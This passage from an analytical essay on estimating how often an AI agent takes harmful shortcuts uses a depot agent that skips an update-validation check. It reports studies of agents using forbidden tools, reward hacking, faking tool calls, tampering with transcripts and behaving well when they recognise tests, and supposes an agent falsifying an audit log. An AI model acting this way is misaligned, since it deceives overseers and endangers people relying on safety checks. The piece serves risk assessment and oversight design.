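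Feasibility describes whether an action is possible, and analysts who use it as a likelihood assume that someone wants to take that action. This is reasonable for the intruder, since writing a malicious steering file is a deliberate act. The depot can't assume the same of the agent, because it still needs to find out whether the agent will take the shortcut.

PropensityBench shows that agents can differ widely in how often they take a harmful action that is equally easy for all of them. Using the forbidden tools took almost no skill, but under full pressure the twelve models that Sehwag and colleagues tested used them at rates ranging from 10.5% to 79.0%. An analyst using attack potential would have had no reason to rate the models differently.

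A feasibility rating can still put an upper limit on the likelihood rating. If the agent has no installation rights and no way to get them, its willingness to skip the check doesn't matter, and the depot can rule that path out. But this works only if the feasibility rating is low because the agent itself can't follow the path. The CVSS rating above is very low because an outsider would struggle to get the agent's privileges.

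### What agents do when a route closes

The security view does account for the way agents search for routes, which a fixed failure rate does not. If agents switch routes as attackers do, the depot has to consider every route they could find.

The blocked-route experiment supports this only in part. Agents took the forbidden shortcut far more often when Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues closed the official route, but still in fewer than one run in five. A determined attacker would probably have taken it in the other runs too. Because the experiment closed a permitted route and each task offered only one kind of shortcut, the results also don't show whether an agent that can't use one forbidden route will look for another.

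Research on reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task properly, comes closer to that question. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8% when researchers hardened the agents' environment, and agents still completed about 83% of their tasks. The total fell too far for the agents to have simply switched to other exploits, unless the new ones went undetected.

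All the measures together cut exploits by 87.7%. On its own, protecting the evaluation system from interference cut them by 41.5%, and restricting access to files cut them by 36.9%. Agents may have switched to another exploit when one was blocked. Different tasks may also have offered different exploits, in which case each measure would help with only some tasks even if no agent switched.

*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) tested a combination of measures that included a way for agents to escalate a problem. Some agents switched to a second type of shortcut, which the researchers call "heuristic" and which rose from 6.9% to 9.4%, but the share of runs with either type of misbehaviour fell from 28.3% to 13.9%. In 152 of the 154 cases where agents escalated, they did not also hack the reward. This is encouraging for a depot that lets its agent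 report a stalled approval, though the result concerns adding a permitted route rather than closing a forbidden one.

The strongest evidence of persistence comes from models in training. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) simulated how societies close loopholes in their rules, adding a patch each time a model exploited one. The models kept finding loopholes over 100 rounds in five environments. Later outputs often relied on the same exploit but looked more compliant with the patch's wording. Exploitation persisted unless a patch repaired the reward itself.

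Training reinforces whatever earns a reward, so a model in this experiment resembles a determined attacker more than an agent with one job to finish by a deadline. The result is still a reason to write safeguards carefully, because a rule that forbids one installation command may leave the agent free to install the same software with another.

Since agents switch paths at least sometimes, it is prudent to rate a capable agent by the easiest path it has left. Breier and Hou offer a systematic way to do this. They say one attack path dominates another if it can cause at least as much damage and requires no more time, expertise, knowledge, access or equipment. When a safeguard can remove the dominant path, analysts deal with that path first and then rerate the other.

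Suppose the depot adds a gate that blocks installation until a log entry shows that the check has passed. The agent can no longer just skip the check, but it may be able to write a false entry in the log. If that takes an expert (6 points) and the same restricted knowledge (3), the total is 9 and the feasibility is still high. The depot therefore has to protect the log as well.

That is good advice for designing a gate, but it can hide progress. An agent that skips a check on one stalled night in five might falsify a log on only one in 500. The gate would then cut the rate of unvalidated installations by 99%, but the feasibility rating would stay the same.

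### The agent as an insider

The depot already trusts some people with the agent's level of access. A technician who can install updates would also score very few points for attack potential, although most technicians never misuse their access. Security teams call the danger from such people insider risk, which includes carelessness as well as malice.

Sehwag and colleagues describe their agents in similar terms. Their threat model has the usual parts of a security analysis, but the threat actor is the agent itself. Its attack surface is the tools it can call, and the assets to protect are safety boundaries such as compliance with policy. They assume that the agent is "not inherently malicious" and wants to complete its task. The danger arises when pressure makes a forbidden action look like the quickest way to finish. This fits the depot's agent much better than a description of a hacker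 does. But to estimate the likelihood of harm, Sehwag and colleagues counted what the agents did instead of rating the effort involved.

Nadella (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies should treat models in general as insiders. The reason given is that anyone or anything both capable and trusted with important systems may err or fall under an attacker's control. Companies have decades of experience managing powerful employees by establishing identity, limiting privileges, logging activity and setting containment boundaries. Nadella wants them to apply the same practices to models, whose behaviour nobody can yet trace to particular training data or weights.

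Nadella's central requirement is that the controls sit outside the model, following a 1970s principle that a program must not be able to bypass the mechanisms enforcing its permissions. No model should be solely responsible for verifying its own work, and an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. Nadella also warns that using one opaque model to watch another can produce "nested black boxes". This is a strong argument for giving the depot a gate that doesn't rely on the agent's report or a second agent's opinion.

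Nadella also asks for tamper-proof records of every meaningful action. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* cites an investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, which estimated that over 7% of the transcripts it reviewed contained deliberately faked tool calls. At least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. This is only one investigation, and its figures may not apply to routine work, but they suggest that the agent should not be able to alter the depot's log.

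The insider comparison is less useful for rating likelihood. Nadella recommends assuming from the start that a model is compromised, which is sensible when designing containment but would give every model the same rating. NIST has separate scales for attacks and accidents, so assessors have to decide whether there was intent before choosing a scale. Monitoring software can work without that decision. Microsoft (2025) describes a tool that detects both intentional and unintentional risky activity by people using AI applications, such as entering sensitive information in a prompt. Such a tool detects conduct that has already occurred, and assessors would still have to turn those detections into a rate.

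The depot can test the agent on a thousand stalled nights to see how often it skips a check, which it can't do with a technician. Insider-threat practice helps the depot choose controls, but these tests are a better basis for estimating likelihood.

### Published scoring schemes for language-model systems

Several groups have adapted security scores to systems built on language models, mostly with attacks on those systems in mind. Much of the research they can draw on is also about attacks. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies of agent security and looked closely at 22 that tested attacks and published materials such as code. Those 22 mostly covered attacks through prompts, memory and tools, usually against single agents. The reviewers also searched for work on misaligned agents, but they selected studies for their relevance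 to security, so their review can't show how much research exists on agents' own choices.

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, use the CVSS exploitability formula to measure the likelihood of attacks on a healthcare assistant. They draw a tree of the steps an attacker could take towards a goal, such as leaking patient records. They use the score of the easiest step where the attacker can choose between steps, and the score of the hardest where the attacker must complete several. They then recalculate the scores with different defences in place.

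This works well for outsiders but less well for the depot's agent, which doesn't have to steal an access key. A stolen key is less useful to an outsider if its permissions are narrow. Nagaraja and Bahsi represent this by raising the privileges required from low to high, which lowers the score from 2.07 to 0.90.

A human approval step also lowers the score, because CVSS counts it as a need for user interaction. In the healthcare example, it reduces the exploitability of a malicious prompt from 2.22 to 1.62. At the depot, an approval that never arrived led the agent to skip the check. If the depot adds an approval step that the agent can get around, the score may fall while the agent gains another reason to take a shortcut. Logging and audits don't make an individual attack harder, so following Nadella's advice on records wouldn't change the depot's score.

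Many of Nagaraja and Bahsi's attack paths have a total score of about 7.5 out of 10. An easy attack over a network has an exploitability of 3.89, a single high impact adds 3.60, and the total rounds up to 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge that equal scores don't mean equal risks, and they use the scores mainly to compare defences. That is a fair use, but the scores don't estimate how often harm will occur.

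Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, do rate likelihood separately. They score ten threats to an agent that monitors a computer network by rating each threat's likelihood, impact and exploitability from 1 to 3 and multiplying the ratings. One threat, goal manipulation, includes an agent whose objectives drift until it favours performance over security, which is close to what happens at the depot. They rate goal manipulation 3 for likelihood, 3 for impact and 1 for exploitability, so it scores 9.

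That ties it for the lowest score of the ten, even though Zambare and colleagues elsewhere give a score of 9 as an example of high priority. Without exploitability, it would tie for the highest. The low exploitability rating makes sense if an attacker has to cause the drift, but drift can also occur without an attacker, and then it doesn't matter how hard it is to cause deliberately. Multiplying by exploitability therefore lowers the score of the kind of risk that the depot is worried about. The ratings are also judgements, since Zambare and colleagues tested only two of the ten threats, neither of which was goal manipulation.

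A more elaborate scheme comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current draft in March 2026. Assessors start with a vulnerability's CVSS score and add an amount for the agent's characteristics:

Score = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

B is the CVSS 4.0 base score. F is the sum of ten factors, including autonomy, access to tools and unpredictable behaviour, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T depends on whether anyone has demonstrated or used an exploit, and defaults to 0.97. M is 1 with weak safeguards and 0.67 with strong ones.

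OWASP says assessors need to shift from "exploitability" to "probability" because agents behave unpredictably, but the formula does not include a measured probability. Suppose the depot's missing gate has a base score of 5.0. The agent scores 1 for autonomy, for control through natural language and for unpredictable behaviour, and 0.5 for each of four other factors, so F is 5. With weak safeguards, the result is 7.4, in the high band. The result is the same whether the agent skips the check on one stalled night in 1,000 or on every second one.

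An agent that skipped the check every time could even score lower. Its behaviour would be entirely predictable, so an assessor could reasonably give it 0 for that factor. F would fall to 4 and the result to 6.9, which is in the medium band.

OWASP also gives an example much like the depot's. A financial agent has to serve customers quickly and enforce a 24-hour wait before resetting an account. Someone poses as a desperate customer, and the agent skips the wait. An attacker creates the urgency in OWASP's example, whereas at the depot the ordinary departure time creates enough urgency by itself.

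The scheme's practical advice suits the depot better than its score does. When most of a score comes from the agent's characteristics, OWASP recommends restricting the agent's autonomy and tools or increasing human oversight, instead of concentrating on the underlying software flaw. Following this advice, the depot would focus on the installation rights. But under a limit that OWASP calls provisional, safeguards can't lower a score by more than a third, so even a gate that stopped every unvalidated file would leave the depot with a score of 5.0.

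## Estimating frequency from opportunities and conditional rates

OWASP's score ignores how often the agent skips the check. A direct estimate of frequency includes that rate as one of its factors:

Harmful events per year = tasks per year × share offering an opportunity × conditional rate × share not caught × share causing harm

An opportunity is a task in which a harmful shortcut is available to the agent and would help it finish. The conditional rate is the share of opportunities in which the agent takes the shortcut. Each factor applies only to the cases that remain after the previous one, so "share not caught" means the share of skipped checks that nobody notices in time.

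### The estimate for the vans

Suppose the depot belongs to a company with 10,000 vans. The company's agent installs four updates a year on each van, deciding separately for every van. The shares in the table are invented.

| Factor | Value | Cases left per year | Closest counterpart in the older methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 40,000 updates | 40,000 | Demands per year |
| Share offering an opportunity | 1% | 400 | Exposure, with feasibility as a condition |
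| Conditional rate | 15% | 60 | None |
| Share not caught | 5% | 3 | Detection of a software tool's errors |
| Share causing harm | 2% | 0.06 | Controllability, in part |

The result is 0.06 crashes a year, or about one in 17 years.

The share offering an opportunity resembles exposure because it measures how often the agent is in a situation where its propensity matters. Feasibility also affects this share, as a yes-or-no condition, because an agent that can't bypass the check has no opportunity. Controllability belongs to the last factor, because some drivers will keep the van in its lane. Neither vehicle standard has a counterpart to the conditional rate. An exposure rating in effect sets it to 100%, and a feasibility rating leaves it out.

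The company can count updates and stalled approvals in its records and measure the conditional rate on simulated nights. It can estimate the share not caught by planting harmless dummy files without a check and counting how many the morning audit finds. If the audit misses 5 out of 100, the true share is probably between 2% and 11%. The last factor depends partly on how often suppliers send defective files, which the validation check's history would show, and partly on a judgement about drivers.

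For comparison, 10,000 vans that each drive 2,000 hours a year drive 20 million hours in total. Steering hardware exactly at the ASIL D limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour would fail dangerously 0.2 times a year across that fleet. This figure can't be compared directly with the agent's 0.06, because the first is a count of episodes of unwanted torque and the second is a count of crashes. Suppose the 2% is the product of a 4% chance that an unchecked file is defective and a 50% chance that the resulting torque leads to a crash. If half of the hardware failures also lead to a crash, the hardware causes 0.1 crashes a year, and the agent adds 60% to that.

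### Changing the conditional rate

With the other inputs fixed, the number of crashes is 0.4 times the conditional rate.

| Conditional rate | Source | Crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | An arbitrary low value | 0.0004 |
| 1.9% | *Instrumental Choices*, official route open | 0.008 |
| 15% | The invented value above | 0.06 |
| 17.6% | *Instrumental Choices*, official route blocked | 0.07 |
| 79% | PropensityBench, highest rate under full pressure | 0.32 |
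| 100% | An agent that always skips the check | 0.40 |

The agent would match the hardware limit at a conditional rate of 25%. The 1.9% rate would be the wrong input even if it came from the company's own agent, because a stalled approval is a blocked route. A team could be wrong by a factor of nine if it measured the rate on nights when approvals arrived and multiplied it by the number of nights when they didn't. Using Anthropic's figure of four incidents in about 481 million transcripts would be similarly misleading, because nobody has counted how many of those transcripts offered a comparable opportunity.

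The share not caught also has to be measured on stalled nights. The supervisor who should have approved the check may also be the person who reads the audit in the morning, so both safeguards fail when the supervisor is away. If the audit then misses half of the skipped checks instead of 5%, the estimate rises tenfold, to 0.6 crashes a year. A low average miss rate could hide this completely.

### When one decision reaches many vans

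So far the agent has decided separately for each van. It might instead decide once for all 40 vans at a depot, or once for the whole fleet. The next table uses the same shares and counts the vans that receive a defective file, whether or not they crash.

| One decision covers | Decisions per year | How often a defective file gets through | Vans affected each time | Average vans per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
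| One van | 40,000 | Once in 8 years | 1 | 0.12 |
| One depot | 1,000 | Once in 330 years | 40 | 0.12 |
| The whole fleet | 4 | Once in 83,000 years | 10,000 | 0.12 |

The average is the same in every row, but the company should strongly prefer an arrangement in which each bad decision reaches fewer vans, because it could survive one bad van but probably not 10,000. A staged release would reduce the damage, since the company could stop after the first few incidents. The estimate therefore needs both the frequency of bad decisions and the number of vans each one reaches.

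Even the first row is oversimplified, because vans that receive the same file from copies of one AI model tend to be affected together.

### How engineers estimate human error

Engineers have estimated how often people get a step wrong since long before AI agents existed, above all in nuclear power. The usual methods of human reliability analysis start with a base error rate for a type of task and multiply it by factors for the conditions. In HEART, a method from the 1980s, the base rate for changing the state of a system by following a procedure, with some checking, is 0.003. A shortage of time can multiply it by up to 11, and a safety feature that is too easy to override by up to 9. The analyst judges how fully each condition applies:

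P = base rate × [(m₁ − 1) × a₁ + 1] × [(m₂ − 1) × a₂ + 1] × …

Here m is the maximum multiplier and a is the proportion of its effect that applies, from 0 to 1. If the deadline at the depot has 40% of its possible effect, it multiplies the rate by 5. If the easy override has 25%, it multiplies the rate by 3. The error probability is then 0.003 × 5 × 3, or 4.5%.

Multiplying probabilities can give impossible answers. With both conditions at full strength and a third, unfamiliarity with the situation, at its maximum of 17, the product is about 5. SPAR-H, a later method for the US nuclear regulator, has a correction for tasks with several bad conditions:

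P = p × k / (p × (k − 1) + 1)

In this formula, p is the base rate and k is the product of the multipliers. With the HEART numbers, it gives 84%. The correction multiplies the odds instead of the probability. UK AISI's logistic model of propensity does the same, although the two fields have little contact.

They differ over what the base rate means. Human reliability analysis mostly concerns people trying to do the job properly. THERP, the 1983 handbook for nuclear plants, excludes malevolent behaviour but allows for operators who depart from the procedure because they believe another way is right or better. The depot's agent is closer to those operators. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats deliberate rule-breaking separately from error and divides it into routine, situational and exceptional violations. In a situational violation, the job itself makes the rule hard to follow, for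 instance through time pressure or missing staff. A check that requires an absent supervisor fits that description well, and the natural remedy is to change the job.

Rates of human violations are hard to obtain because people hide their violations and behave better when watched. The company can test its agent on simulated nights, so in this respect the method may suit agents better than the people it was designed for.

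The human multipliers can't be assumed to apply to AI agents. *Instrumental Choices* found that stressing the stakes made no difference to the agents, while a blocked route multiplied the odds of a shortcut by about 11. The same kind of warning also stopped Opus 4.7 far more reliably than Mythos 5, so a multiplier measured on one model may not hold for the next. The company would need its own table of multipliers and would have to check it each time it changed models.

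### What a clean test can show

Suppose the agent goes through n simulated nights without skipping a check. If the nights are independent and its true conditional rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. It is roughly 3/n, as it was for failure-free operating hours, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 297 nights without a skipped check, the bound is about 1%, and a skipped check on one of those nights would raise it to about 1.6%.

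A rate of 1% would still allow four skipped checks a year, but only 0.004 crashes, a twenty-fifth of the hardware's 0.1. The company could run such a test in days, whereas demonstrating the original estimate of 0.06 crashes a year directly would take about two million updates without a crash, or 50 years. The best practical argument for splitting the estimate into factors is that each factor is common enough to measure, even though their product is too rare to observe.

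Small tests provide much weaker evidence than they appear to. The 21 clean blocked runs for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 still left a rate of 13% possible. That rate would mean 0.05 crashes a year, hardly better than the hypothetical agent's 0.06.

The bound also assumes that the runs are independent. If the 297 runs are 27 different nights with 11 reruns each, and outcomes within a night have a correlation of 0.5, they carry as much information as about 50 independent runs, and the bound is 6%. The bound would also be higher if the agent could recognize tests. If it spotted four-fifths of them and always behaved well in those, only about 59 runs would be informative, and the bound would be 5%. Nobody knows the right correction for either problem, so the company would do better to spend its budget on more varied nights than on more reruns.

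### Forecasting from the worst test cases

A test with no failures can still help forecast them if the testers look at how close each run came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a small test. A model's output varies from run to run, so each prompt has its own probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. One prompt may produce it once in a hundred runs and another once in a million, and a test that runs each prompt once will probably miss both. Jones and colleagues estimate these probabilities and extrapolate from the highest ones to predict the maximum among far more prompts.

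They first convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as the highest flood in a century, predicts that the top end of many distributions approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape. The share S of prompts that score above ψ then follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

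log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks −log p by the same factor.

Suppose the agent's probability of skipping the check is at least 10⁻³ in the worst 1 in 100 of the company's simulated nights, and at least 10⁻² in the worst 1 in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2. Extending the line gives another one-third reduction at each step, to 1.33 (a probability of 4.6%) for the worst night in 10,000 and 0.89 (13%) for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 nights with one run each would very likely have shown no skipped checks.

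In the main experiment, a model without the usual training to refuse wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues applied an extreme-value method to between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, for two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They missed by 1.7 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 50, so the worst forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores missed by 2.4 powers of ten on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

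The method was more accurate with more data. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast misuse across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. They also report successful forecasts of power-seeking actions, and of some behaviours at up to a thousand times the number of prompts tested.

The forecast addresses the problem of scale but not that of unrealistic tests, because it assumes that test prompts and real ones come from the same distribution. It is also sensitive to chance, because it is based on ten prompts, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's replies. Forecasts for agents also require more computation. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could get the probability of a particular harmful text directly from the model, without generating it thousands of times. A night at the depot involves many steps and replies from tools,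 so the company would have to rerun it. To estimate a 0.1% probability that the agent skips the check on a given night, the company would need several thousand reruns of that night alone.

Whether this is worth the cost depends on how many opportunities there are. The company's annual estimate uses the average probability over all stalled nights, and a night that occurs once in 100,000 contributes almost nothing to it. A developer whose model runs thousands of fleets will meet such nights regularly. Jones and colleagues also calculate an aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n prompts produces the behaviour:

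Aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If every p is 0.1%, the company has a 33% chance of at least one skipped check in a year of 400 opportunities. Among a hundred such companies, at least one skipped check is practically certain.

### How AI developers and reviewers express likelihood

Some estimates of far larger AI risks have the same form as the one for the vans. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, which dealt mainly with catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control, and compares two leading methods. The first, by Murray and colleagues, combines the frequency of initiating events, the probability that the chain of events runs to completion, and the size of the harm. Barrett and colleagues applied it to cyberattacks by estimating the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance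 of success at each step, and the damage. The method therefore includes the number of attempts, which an effort rating leaves out.

Much of the input is judgement. Experts, or language models standing in for them, estimate the parameters from benchmark scores. A computer then repeatedly draws a random value for each parameter from its plausible range, which turns the experts' uncertainty into a range for annual damage.

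Workshop participants had doubts about every source of data. Benchmarks show whether a capability exists but reveal little about how likely anyone is to use it. Incidents are reported selectively, and the records seldom give enough detail to establish what the AI contributed. Experts are slow, expensive and subject to bias, and they struggle without data to calibrate on. The company is in a better position because a simulated stalled night is the kind of scenario-specific test the participants wanted.

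Jackson and colleagues also object that most current models treat their parameters as independent, which is rarely justified. Five parameters form ten pairs, and ten parameters form 45. Any pair might be related, as the stalled approval and the missed audit are through the absent supervisor. The second method they discuss uses Bayesian networks, diagrams that record how the probability of one event depends on others. A Bayesian network can easily represent the supervisor's effect on both events, but it cannot directly represent a feedback loop, such as when the company adds a safeguard in response to an agent and the agent then changes its route because of it. The tables behind the diagram also grow quickly, since an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities.

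AI companies mostly use words to rate likelihood. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) described the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". A later Anthropic report used almost the same phrase, before the company raised the rating to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a security perspective, notes that a rating for chemical and biological risks also worsened in hindsight, after Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. An unnoticed gap like this can leave a figure for the share not caught wrong for a long time.

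Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) builds its rating from steps much like the van's factors. Anthropic grants that some misalignment is known to exist, but argues that the expected harm is low and that catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated. By contrast, it considers severe misalignment that is pervasive and unknown "very unlikely" to exist, but only "somewhat likely to be mitigated" before it led to catastrophe.

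Readers can follow this reasoning but can't calculate a single risk from its verbal ratings. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means 70%, the remaining risk is 0.3%. If they mean 10% and 55%, which are also fair readings, it is 4.5%, fifteen times as much.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. They also thought, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They put less weight on safeguards and alignment training, called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have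 vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR kept its conclusions.

So the two organisations agree that the product of the factors is small but disagree about which factor makes it small. This matters because a low rating based on good safeguards could still hold when a more capable model arrives, while one based on limited capability has to be redone for each more capable model. A rating of "low" doesn't show which factor it depends on, but a list of the factors would, even with rough values.

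Agreement on a risk rating may not settle what to do about the risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Numbers, bands and worst cases

The van estimate of 0.06 crashes a year looks like a measurement, but it comes from multiplying guesses, so printing it without a range would be misleading. The company knows how many updates it installs, but each of the four shares could easily be three times too high or too low. If those errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result is uncertain by a factor of about nine, from 0.007 to 0.54 crashes a year. If all four are wrong in the same direction, the factor is 81, and the true figure could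 be nearly five crashes a year.

Very small results are the least trustworthy. In the fleet-wide table, a defective file gets through once in 83,000 years, or 0.000012 times a year. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the calculation has missed something important and the true frequency is once in ten years. That possibility alone adds 0.0001 a year, about eight times the original estimate. Below a certain level, the estimate mostly reflects how confident the analysts are in their model.

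The most likely omission is another pathway. The formula covers one shortcut, but a complete estimate would add up all of them, including those nobody has thought of. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a basic difference between AI and the systems for which engineers developed such calculations. Analysts can divide a power network into generators, lines and breakers and combine their known failure rates. A language model has no such parts, its behaviour changes with new releases, and it can fail in ways nobody anticipated.

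Wisakanto and colleagues respond by keeping the structure of probabilistic risk assessment, which the nuclear and aerospace industries use to trace chains of events from a first fault to a disaster, but not its exact probabilities. Assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each covering about a factor of ten, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind every choice. The researchers think this allows reasoned estimates for events with no historical record.

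Bands imply less precision than a single figure, but they don't remove the uncertainty. The van estimate of 0.06 falls in the band from 0.01 to 0.1, but its range of 0.007 to 0.54 overlaps three bands. An assessor who had to choose one band would again be overconfident, so it seems better to report every band the evidence allows. Bands with numerical limits still permit arithmetic, unlike the classes on a purely ordinal scale.

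A worst-case rating avoids estimating the least certain factor by assuming that the agent always skips the check when approval stalls. This gives 0.4 crashes a year, four times the figure for the hardware. The company needs no propensity tests, and the assumption remains valid when the developer updates the model or the agent recognises a simulation. However, the estimate is an upper limit only for the listed pathways, and its other factors can still be wrong. The rating also doesn't fall if the company chooses a more careful agent, and it may lead the company to spend money on a gate that prevents one crash in 2,500 years.

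The company could choose differently for different decisions. Jackson and colleagues cite work by Touzet and colleagues, who want firm guarantees against categorically unacceptable events and probabilistic assessment for the rest. The company could apply this by requiring a gate outside the agent's control for any release to the whole fleet, regardless of the agent's test results. For single vans, where a mistake is serious but contained, it could rely on the estimated range and next test whichever factor widens that range most.
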